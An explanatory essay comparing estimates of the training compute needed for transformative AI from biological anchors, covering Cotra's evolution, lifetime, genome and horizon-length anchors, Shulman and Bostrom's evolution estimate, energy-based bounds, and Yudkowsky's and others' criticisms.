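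Nematodes dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. At Cotra's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, one human brain does as much computing as 100 billion nematodes, but there are about 140 billion nematodes for every person. Today's seven or eight billion people together therefore do slightly less computing than the nematodes, and for nearly all of the past the gap was far larger. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million, which at the same rate would have performed at most 1e22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' 1e25. Before humans existed, tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor over the whole period as something like a nematode.

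Including insects could plausibly raise Cotra's total several-fold. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are 1e19 insects, and a fruit fly's brain has about 50 million connections. At one operation per connection per second, 1e19 fruit flies would perform 5e26 FLOP/s, fifty times Cotra's figure for nematodes. The real number is lower because most insects have much smaller brains than a fruit fly.

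A billion processors, each running continuously at 1e14 FLOP/s, would need about 32 billion years to perform 1e41 FLOP, more than twice the age of the universe.

Cotra treats 1e41 as the middle of a range with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and more weight on lower values than on higher ones. She thinks engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, which is a reason to lower the figure. There are also two reasons to raise it. Evolution had to develop the precursors of neurons, and simulating the DNA of an early animal might take more computing than simulating its few neurons. She leaves the figure where it is and calls this "an easy fudge". So 1e41 is a rough estimate of how much computing nervous systems have done rather than a careful estimate of what rerunning evolution would take.

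Cotra nevertheless thinks there is about a 90 percent chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough for transformative AI, using the algorithms of 2020. She could see someone defending 75 percent, but not 50. One of her reasons, which doesn't depend on rerunning evolution, is that developers could use this much computation to train a system more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. She doubts that anyone, including experts, could be confident that such a large training run would fail.

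That is a decent argument, and it avoids most of the objections to simulating evolution. But it works equally well for any amount of compute too large to make confident predictions about. If this is the main reason for believing in the upper bound, evolution's history is little more than a source for the number.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom begin by asking which parts of evolution engineers would have to repeat. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus number about 5e30, vastly more than all animals, and much of evolution went into developing their chemistry. But engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't need to reinvent how cells obtain energy. If the important discoveries are all in the structure of nervous systems, only the last billion years or less of evolution are relevant.

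They also point out that testing the candidates usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm. To test a candidate for intelligence, a program might have to simulate how its brain develops, learns and thinks, so they count neurons instead of animals. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To be generous, they assume that all 1e19 insects have as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 1e24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to account for birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, reaching 1e25. Humans before agriculture had fewer than 1e18 neurons in total.

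Shulman and Bostrom next consider how much detail to simulate, from models that treat groups of neurons together to models that divide each neuron into many compartments. They then suppose that engineers want to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer must run a billion times faster than nature. They give the resulting range as 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s.

The bottom of the range does not follow from their assumptions, though the top does. Their simplest single-neuron models use about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the more abstract ones use two to three orders of magnitude less, which leaves at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying 1e25 neurons by 1 FLOP/s and by the speed-up of 1e9 gives 1e34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the printed 1e31. The printed figure would require each neuron to use only one operation every 17 minutes. The most likely explanation is a mistake, such as subtracting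 the same three orders of magnitude twice.

These figures are rates, and Cotra's 1e41 is a total. Multiplying by the 3e7 seconds in a year makes them comparable:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | 1e40 | 4e47 |
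| Neurons with many compartments | 1e9 to 1e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

With the low end corrected, Shulman and Bostrom's range starts slightly above Cotra's estimate. The printed low end would correspond to a total of 3e38, well below her estimate. The corrected low end is close to Cotra's figure partly by coincidence. She assumes the worms have only about 3e23 neurons in total, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's 1e25, but allows about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Both estimates also depend on the number of small animals, which is poorly known.

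The correction also strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress at the pace of the time would not close the gap. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 1e16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude, giving a machine of about 1e31 FLOP/s. Their conclusion only just holds with their printed low end, but with the corrected figure of 1e34, such a machine would still be a thousand times too slow.

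A total in FLOP also does not capture how fast the simulation would have to run. To replay evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate each second in a nanosecond, during which a 3-gigahertz processor completes three clock cycles. Adding processors does not solve this, because each generation has to live before the next can inherit from it. Engineers would have to shorten the simulated lives, use far fewer generations or wait much longer than a year.

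### How much of the search was waste

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't. A bigger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal is likely to die before it benefits from much of what it learns. Shulman and Bostrom add that a great deal of selection went into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it does not use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones.

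Engineers could avoid much of this by selecting directly for performance on increasingly hard intelligence tests, and by intervening when the search got stuck on a design that no small change improves. Cotra adds that they could use smaller populations and less noisy tests of the abilities they want. Natural populations are as large as their food and habitat allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Survival is a very noisy test of a brain, since a well-designed animal can easily die by accident.

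Simulating smaller populations could reduce the compute enormously, but the size of the reduction is hard to calculate. Simulating 1e15 worms at a time instead of 1e21 would cut Cotra's total by six orders of magnitude if the search took the same number of generations. But a smaller population also produces fewer new mutations, so useful ones would appear less often. Engineers might have to run more generations to compensate, which would cancel part of the reduction.

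Shulman and Bostrom write that engineers could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude in total, and they do not claim to know which. These savings would reduce Cotra's 1e41 FLOP to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. The last figure is a thousandth of the compute used to train ResNet-152 to classify photographs. The uncertainty about waste alone is at least as large as the 17 orders of magnitude between the lifetime anchor and the higher evolution anchor. This greatly weakens evolution's total as an estimate of what AGI needs, but not as an upper bound.

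Existing AI systems give some evidence that AI developers can use far less computation than evolution did. In 2019 DeepMind used about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level. Cotra points out that this is less than the computation in one second of evolutionary history. If AI developers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and similar to jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Its training took an estimated 2e25 FLOP, or about two seconds of computation by the nematodes in Cotra's estimate.

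However, both systems learned partly from records of human play or human writing, and so used what evolved brains had already worked out. They show that engineers can obtain some abilities with far less computation than evolution used, but not how much computation this would take from scratch.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the training method. Mutation changes a design at random, whether or not the change helps, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each parameter in a network to reduce the error. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of Cotra's report, considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient by comparison that he would give the evolution anchor a weight of only 3 percent, according to Ahuja and Schmidt.

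Another reason to doubt the estimate is that nearly all of Cotra's 1e41 FLOP comes from creatures with tiny nervous systems, such as worms, most of which were not ancestors of humans. The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thinks that the abilities relevant to general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years. A population of ten million animals with human-sized brains would have performed about 3e36 FLOP over that period. That is roughly one thirty-thousandth of Cotra's total, even though the calculation generously assumes that every ancestor had a modern brain.

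But worms may have contributed more than this suggests. If bees and mice can learn new skills, some of the machinery for learning is much older than apes, and most of its evolution may have happened in small animals. Engineers cannot assume that they would get this machinery without a search. Including all the worms is reasonable in an upper bound, where irrelevant computation only makes the result looser, but much less reasonable in a best guess.

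### The cost of simulating an environment

Evolution took place in a physical world that did not have to be computed. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra counts the computing needed to simulate neurons but leaves out the complex environment in which the animals lived. He does not know how large the error is, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude. This objection is more serious than the objection that evolution was wasteful, because it could mean that 1e41 FLOP is not enough.

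Ahuja and Schmidt describe a similar objection by Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report. Lin says the search would need to simulate not only the environment but also bodies with senses and limbs to connect brains to it. She does not expect this to be technically impossible, given how far virtual reality has come, but thinks it could take a significant fraction of the total compute.

Her other addition is a range of possible designs for the search to explore. Brains differ from the neural networks of 2020 in many ways, including connections that form complicated feedback loops and a structure that can change during an animal's life. Nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes all of this and is still practical to search. Evolution already had such a set in the variations that DNA allows. A program that searched the wrong set could use 1e41 FLOP without success.

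How much compute the environment adds depends on how detailed it has to be. Sempere's examples include the computer game Minecraft, whose recommended hardware performs about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere on a machine that performs about 4e13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running such hardware for the whole of evolution would take between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 1e41. But these figures are for one machine simulating one world, and a Minecraft world could not hold 1e21 worms.

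A fairer test is to give the environment as much compute as the animals' nervous systems, which would only double Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that 1e25 FLOP/s comes to 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre, so each five-by-five-metre patch would have as much computing power as the recommended hardware for Minecraft. That might be enough for large animals, especially if the program used less compute on empty areas. But divided among the worms, it is only 10,000 FLOP/s each. If every worm needed surroundings as detailed as a game of Minecraft, the total would rise to about 5e48 FLOP.

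Shulman and Bostrom think such detail is unnecessary. Testing an animal's abilities could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for its whole natural life. AI programs already develop in very abstract settings, such as game tournaments or collections of mathematical theorems. A setting designed to reward abstract reasoning might also produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature, which often rewards quick instinctive reactions. Cotra likewise expects the environment to take much less computing to run than the AI system.

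This reply is plausible, but it weakens the link with evolution. Evolution is evidence that a search in the natural world can produce human intelligence, but much weaker evidence that the same amount of searching would succeed in a tournament of simple games. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might still produce intelligence. They gave up partly because the result would have depended only on their guesses about what might be enough, and no longer on what evolution did.

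A more radical objection is that the calculation should not single out neurons. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose, compares evolution with learning in a single lifetime. When a child learns, changes in the brain directly improve what the child can do, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation. Evolution improves DNA instead. An animal's neurons affect its DNA's success only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, which is equally true of its heart, its digestion and much of the world around it. The writer concludes that a safe upper bound has to include all of this, down to the molecules.

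The estimate is deliberately crude. It assumes 1e28 atoms in a person and 1e10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other living things and the environment, which gives 1e44 atoms. At one operation per atom per second for 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e60 FLOP. The post prints 1e70, which does not follow from these numbers, and Ahuja and Schmidt correct it to 1e60. They also consider one operation per atom per second much too low and the factor of a million arbitrary.

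Meandering Moose is right that natural selection acts on whole organisms. But engineers can change a design at random without simulating DNA, because a program can alter the description of a neural network directly. Nor do they need to simulate a heart to find out whether a network reasons well. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence from the computation people would need to produce it with a similar kind of search. The 1e60 figure is an estimate of the first, but an upper bound on the compute for AGI requires only the second. Meandering Moose mainly concludes that we should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive, and does not predict that developers will need anywhere near 1e60 operations.

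### Estimates based on energy

The sun's energy also puts a limit on evolution's computation, because computing takes energy and nearly all the energy available to life on Earth comes from the sun. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil used this to make an estimate that, unlike a count of what animals' nervous systems do, does not depend on the number of worms or on how much computing a neuron does.

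He starts from an energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year for the whole planet. He then applies Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is about 3e-23 joules, so the budget would pay for about 1e47 erasures a year. Evolution cannot have come anywhere near this, and Erdil makes four deductions:

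- two to three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five orders of magnitude, because real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy
- two to three orders of magnitude, because most of the energy does not go into evolution
- two orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin instead of 3

These deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil uses 11, which leaves 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range would give 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP.

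Ahuja and Schmidt consider this a more reliable upper bound than Cotra's, because it should cover everything that nervous systems did and more. But they note that a computer can use far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses, so the Earth's energy budget may not be enough to simulate the Earth. The estimate therefore does not resolve Sempere's objection about the environment. It is also unclear which natural processes count as computing. A firing neuron presumably does, but it is harder to say whether the decay of a dead plant or the loss of a gene from a population should.

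They then try to lower the bound by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of real organisms. One version divides the energy a human brain uses by the FLOP it performs, and the other uses the energy in a person's daily food instead. They reason that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does on average, since most sunlight isn't used to process information. Their upper bounds are 6e40 FLOP using the brain and 2e40 using food, both slightly below Cotra's 1e41. Their best guesses are about 9e37 and 2e37.

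The agreement with Cotra supports Ahuja and Schmidt's estimate less than it appears to. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4e33 joules, enough for 2e47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. That is about three million times their upper bound, so their calculation must include another large reduction, which the text of their report does not explain. They published the report as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked its facts.

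Erdil assumes that between a thousandth and a hundredth of the Earth's energy goes into evolution. At the brain's efficiency, that much energy would allow 2e44 to 2e45 FLOP, which is close to his own figure and about four orders of magnitude above Cotra's.

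## Estimates between the two, and the view that biology gives no useful bound

Cotra put 10 percent of the weight in her forecast on the total computation of evolution and 5 percent on the computation of one lifetime. Most of the rest went to estimates between the two. For these, she based the size of the AI system on the brain and used the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training a system of that size would need. The number of neurons affects these estimates because it helps determine the size of the system, but it is only one of several inputs.

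### A brain-sized model, plus the cost of training it

Cotra calculates the training compute with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

- F is the model's running compute, in FLOP per "subjective second". As Epoch AI explains, a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time needed to process three or four words, however fast the machine is.
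- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^a is the number of training examples the model needs. Cotra estimated K and a from theory and from experience with existing networks. If a is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples.
- H is the "effective horizon length", meaning how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a system that predicts the next word, this is about the length of a word. For one that handles customer-service calls, it could be as long as a whole call, though Cotra expects it to be shorter.

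Cotra sets F at 1e16 FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, because she expects engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. She then works out P from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. To match the speed at which people talk, read and react, a model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. That comes to between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra uses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters. This is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain and about 550 times the size of PaLM.

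With K = 1,700 and a = 0.8, the model needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14, examples. The total then depends on how long each example lasts:

- one second: 1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14 = 6.5e30, or roughly 1e31 FLOP
- one year: 1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14 = 2e38, or roughly 1e38 FLOP

The lower figure is ten million times the lifetime anchor, and the higher one is about a thousandth of the evolution anchor.

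An error in the estimate of the brain's running compute affects the training total twice, because a larger model takes more compute to run and also needs more examples. If the brain did ten times as much computing as Cotra assumes, the total would rise about 63-fold. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes a little over seven in the training total. But the horizon, which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty, could be anything from one second to 32 years, so her formula would give totals spanning nine orders of magnitude even if neuroscientists knew exactly how much computation the brain does.

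### Why each example might have to last for years

AI systems need far more practice than people do. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota, trained for the equivalent of 7,000 years. The text used to train GPT-3 would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

Cotra argues that this isn't enough for a single model that transforms the economy. To replace workers in many jobs, the model has to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as they do. To speed up science, it has to absorb ideas that were not in its training data. Gradient descent had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient at this kind of learning, so she expected developers to turn to meta-learning, in which gradient descent slowly finds a model that has its own, much faster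 way of learning.

To find out which of two models learns better, developers have to let both learn something and compare the results. If the skill takes months to learn, each comparison requires months of experience. The same was true of natural selection, because an animal's ability to learn affected its number of offspring only over the course of its life. Cotra thinks the average generation lasted several months or years while evolution was improving the ability to learn, so she takes that as the default horizon. She takes only the length of each test from evolution. She doesn't assume that developers must repeat all of evolution's computation, since they would still use gradient descent instead of random mutation.

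Her example is a model that can master an unfamiliar video game in a few hours, as a person can. She guesses that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. If each training example lasts one hour, she calculates that training would take 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (Her printed calculation uses 1e11 parameters, but the result matches 3 billion.) That price is a reasonable explanation for why nobody had trained such a model, but it also means that the lack of one was hardly a test of her hypothesis.

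Year-long examples would be extremely hard to supply. A model that needs 6.5e14 of them would need 650 trillion years of experience, nearly all of it in simulation and much faster than real time. Cotra imagines many copies of the model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. So simulating an environment is a problem here too, even though the FLOP total is far below evolution's.

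She also gives reasons why the horizon may be much shorter. Human supervisors can reward behaviour whose benefits come later, as adults do when they praise children for doing homework or brushing their teeth. Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them to make a complicated decision. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples. A typical Dota game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to play strongly with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

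A realistic training run would mix short and long examples, and the average length is very sensitive to the mixture. In one illustration, a fixed share of the data goes to skills that take one second, the same share of the remainder goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. If the share is 80 percent, the average length is 15 minutes. If it is 20 percent, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Cotra initially expected the longest skills to account for most of the compute, but became very uncertain.

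### Searching among genomes instead of brains

Cotra's formula also allows a way of copying evolution that takes less compute. Evolution searched among genomes, which are compact instructions for growing a brain, rather than among all possible arrangements of synapses. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so her genome anchor gives the model one parameter per byte, or 7.5e8, while keeping its running compute at 1e16. The number of neurons then affects the compute needed to run the model but not the number of parameters to train.

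Cotra assumes horizons of between one and 32 years, typically about five, because natural selection acted on whole lives. The formula gives about 2e10 examples and a total of roughly 3e34 FLOP. Her median is lower, at 3e33 FLOP, because she combines a range of values for each quantity instead of single numbers. Both totals are thousands of times smaller than the total for an ordinary network trained on year-long examples.

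Nobody knows how to build such a model. Each parameter would have to control more than 10 million operations per subjective second, compared with about 30 in the ordinary networks Cotra assumes. Researchers would have to understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent an equally compact recipe. Cotra doubts they could do this quickly, and points out that if it were easy they would already be using the method to save compute. Even with a recipe, gradient descent might not work well on it.

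She finds it more plausible to use the genome as a rough guide to how many long examples an ordinary network needs. The network would learn most of its skills from short examples, and would need long ones only for about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. But she is sceptical of this too, because of the video-game example. The mouse genome is about the same size as ours. If a mouse-like learner needed one hour-long example for each byte of its genome, training it would take 2.7e23 FLOP and cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried to train models that learn complex new skills in minutes, but had not succeeded by 2020. This is decent evidence that they lacked such a method then, but it does not show that none exists.

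### The weights Cotra gave each anchor

The table shows her median estimate for each anchor and the probability she gave that anchor in the part of her report where she discusses them. The estimates all assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Length of one example | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not specified | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
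| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | not specified | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary gives 15 percent for short horizons and 20 percent for long ones, the reverse of her own figures. The three neural-network anchors total 65 percent in both versions.

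The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she says that other people's could reasonably differ. She thought there was about an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon amount of compute, or less, would be enough, though she could see someone putting the chance nearer to a third. She favoured the medium range because she expected tricks such as human feedback to shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred, but probably not a million.

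Her median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. She first raised the figure a thousandfold because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and because babies may be born with an understanding of faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn. Christiano had also briefly compared human technology with its natural counterparts, and found that people typically need 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources as nature does to make things.

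She raised the figure roughly another tenfold because no company had yet built transformative AI. At 2020 prices, 1e24 FLOP cost around $10 million. If that were enough, she reasoned, some company would probably have trained transformative AI already, or at least have built something with an enormous economic effect. She therefore ruled out anything below the 1e23 FLOP used for AlphaStar and gave less probability to amounts between 1e23 and 1e27. This argument is sensible if companies know what to train, but much weaker if transformative AI requires a method nobody has thought of, since no company could have paid to use it.

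### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that it is a mistake to estimate AGI's compute needs from the brain. The essay is written as a dialogue with imagined versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. His main argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can draw that much power, because brains and chips use electricity so differently that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks brains and AGI will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only looks more useful because we know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

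However, Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades before they became competitive, which happened only when more compute was available. This makes operations a much better measure than watts. But it shows only that more compute helps, not that anything special happens when a computer reaches the brain's figure, so Yudkowsky's objection stands on that point.

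He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of available compute, but not the other two. The brain is a single data point about how much compute evolution needed, using its own strange methods. On this view, a more careful estimate of the brain's operations does not improve the forecast.

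Yudkowsky also does not accept that running AGI takes at least as much compute as a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 100 steps in sequence during a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far fewer operations when each step can use the result of the previous one. He also says that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. This argument is weaker, because the brain could waste energy on each operation without performing any unnecessary operations.

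Yudkowsky also cites earlier forecasts that he considers failures. By his account, Moravec's 1988 book predicted human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate for the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil put the brain's figure at 2e16 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. In about 2006 someone on the internet added up all the computation of evolution, got about 1e43 operations, and concluded that AGI was not coming soon. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, this forecaster claims to have corrected Moravec's mistake by counting the computation it took to design the brain, not just to run it. Yudkowsky also counts his own 1999 forecast as a failure. As a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that surpasses humanity by improving itself.

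When Cotra combined her compute estimates with trends in prices, spending and algorithms, the median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Yudkowsky connects this with Charles Platt's remark that forecasts always put strong AI about 30 years away. The coincidence is a reason for suspicion, but it hardly refutes her forecast, since a 30-year forecast can be right. The older failures are more informative, though mainly about the mistake of estimating the compute needed to run a brain and assuming that the software would follow. Moravec and Kurzweil both did this, while Cotra at least tried to estimate what producing the software would take.

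Yudkowsky makes a more specific criticism of how Cotra treats better algorithms. She assumed that they halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. By his calculation, that implies roughly a 50-fold improvement between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to match any 2021 AI system using only 2006 methods and about 50 times as much compute. He thinks this is plainly false, because in 2006 nobody could get good results from much deeper networks, however much compute they used. New methods often make it possible to use amounts of compute that older methods could not put to use, and a steady rate of improvement does not capture that.

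In a 2026 comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the reader David Schneider-Joseph identifies a similar gap in Cotra's adjustment from brain to machine. Her reference points for the efficiency of AI designs relative to the brain included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and the number of operations a graphics processor performs per watt. Most of these have little to do with machine-learning algorithms. Schneider-Joseph points out that they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

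If he is right, the adjustment conflicts with another part of her model. At the rate of progress she assumes, better algorithms should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over 20 years, so an adjustment meant to describe the algorithms of 2020 should have been very different in 2000. He quotes the adjustment as 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, but she raises the brain's figure by only one order of magnitude when she calculates the anchors. Using 2.5 would raise her training totals about 500-fold. His point implies that the size of the model, the quantity most closely tied to neurons and synapses, reflects very little of what researchers knew about building AI. It does not apply to the whole formula, because K and a come partly from experiments with neural networks.

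Yudkowsky suggests a slightly better method for people who insist on using biology. It places the computation needed to create AGI between two bad anchors, the computation evolution used to produce brains and the computation needed to run one brain. As researchers learn more, the requirement falls from the first towards the second. He imagines that someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had to run a tournament of evolving programs, using about 1e43 operations. He estimates that the discovery of gradient descent has since reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude.

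Adding up the compute needed to run one brain over a childhood gives the lower end of Yudkowsky's range, the lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP. Ten orders of magnitude below 1e43 is 1e33, which is close to Cotra's medium-horizon estimate of 3e34. But Yudkowsky does not regard this as a forecast. He calls it a clever argument for people whose errors he can't entirely correct, and advises against using it to predict a date.

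### What the anchors can bound

Karnofsky uses the anchors to bound the date of transformative AI rather than to pinpoint it, and he accepts much of this criticism. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by training one huge model through brute trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy first, attracting money and generating data that make later systems more capable. He also accepts that compute is probably not the only obstacle, because researchers may struggle to find the right training data and environments. He grants, too, that a breakthrough could make transformative AI arrive much sooner.

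Karnofsky uses Cotra's report to judge roughly how surprised he should be if transformative AI arrived by different dates. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms. Karnofsky therefore gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance by then. His intuition was a little higher, but he lowered his estimate because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic. He gives at least a 10 percent chance by 2036 and about a two in three chance by 2100, when developers might be able to afford as much computation as all animals have ever done.

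These are bounds only in a loose sense, since he leaves a one in three chance that transformative AI does not arrive by the end of the century. Besides biology, they depend on Cotra's projections of prices and spending, which he uses to turn an amount of compute into a date, and on his assumption that several decades of work would overcome the other obstacles. Cotra's headline forecast of the 2050s now looks too late, as Astral Codex Ten concludes. But an upper bound on the compute needed can be correct even if AGI arrives earlier and uses less.

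Whether each figure is an upper bound on training compute depends on what developers are able to do:

| Anchor | The amount would be enough if |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | developers had a design that learns as well as a newborn's brain |
| Neural network, short or medium horizon | skills learned from brief examples carried over to work that lasts for months |
| Genome | developers had a recipe as compact as the genome, and could train a model through it |
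| Neural network, long horizon | the training methods of 2020 worked at brain size, and developers could supply the long examples |
| Evolution | a second search in a simulated world succeeded as the first one did |

The lifetime and evolution anchors refer to processes that produced human intelligence, but the neural-network anchors, as Epoch AI notes, do not correspond to any biological process. They are better described as estimates of what it would take to train a model as good as the brain. These anchors base the model's size on the brain, but the claim that training would succeed comes from extrapolating the behaviour of much smaller networks. Most of the weight in Cotra's forecast is therefore on figures that are only partly biological, and the strongest reasons for or against them have to come from machine learning.

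In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the method would work. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size Cotra calculates, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Nobody has trained an ordinary network with 3e14 parameters, so his suspicion remains untested at full size. But it looks much weaker than it did in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's retrospective credits Cotra with being right about the benefits of scale.

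The imagined opponent then objects that if Cotra's method might not work, her estimate could be too low, so Yudkowsky cannot also say that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky admits that the objection is partly fair. He says that biology tells us very little about when AGI will arrive, and that he thinks her dates are too late for unrelated reasons.

Yudkowsky's own example of 1960 also partly supports Karnofsky's view. If a tournament of programs using 1e43 operations would have produced AGI, then 1e43 operations is an upper bound on the compute needed, and it comes from biology. Yudkowsky objects that this bound is too loose to help anyone predict a date, because researchers will almost certainly find a method that needs less computation first. That is a good objection to using evolution's total as a best guess, but a weaker one when the question is only whether AGI could require far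 more computation than people will ever have.

None of the anchors gives a lower bound, because none rules out a method that needs less compute. The only lower limit in Cotra's estimates is 1e23 FLOP, below which she set the probability to zero. She based this limit on what companies had failed to build by 2020 and expected it to fall as algorithms improved.

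## How much of the brain's ability is learned after birth

The lifetime anchor is enough only for developers who already have a design that learns as well as a newborn's brain, so it matters how much of a person's ability that design contains. Evolution may have supplied little more than a good way of learning. Or a newborn may already have most of the machinery for seeing, speaking and reasoning, with experience only filling in details such as vocabulary. In that case, developers would have to repeat much more of evolution's search or get the same machinery some other way.

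In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes, and mostly rejects, the view that evolution has put a great deal of fine-tuned machinery into the brain, making it a bit like a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes of experience instead of one. A million lifetimes at 1e24 FLOP each would total 1e30 FLOP, close to Cotra's median for a brain-sized network trained on short examples.

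### Why birth is a poor dividing line

The time at which an ability appears doesn't reliably show whether it is inherited or learned. A fetus hears sounds and moves its limbs, so learning can begin in the womb. Newborns, for instance, prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's.

Before the eyes receive any light, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the developing retina, and the visual cortex may use them as crude practice images. This could explain why neurons in the visual cortex still come to prefer edges at particular angles when experimenters keep an animal's eyelids closed from birth. Blocking the waves substantially disrupts the visual cortex, and mice bred to have less orderly waves fail to track moving stripes. So the genome seems to provide some of the practice images that the cortex learns from.

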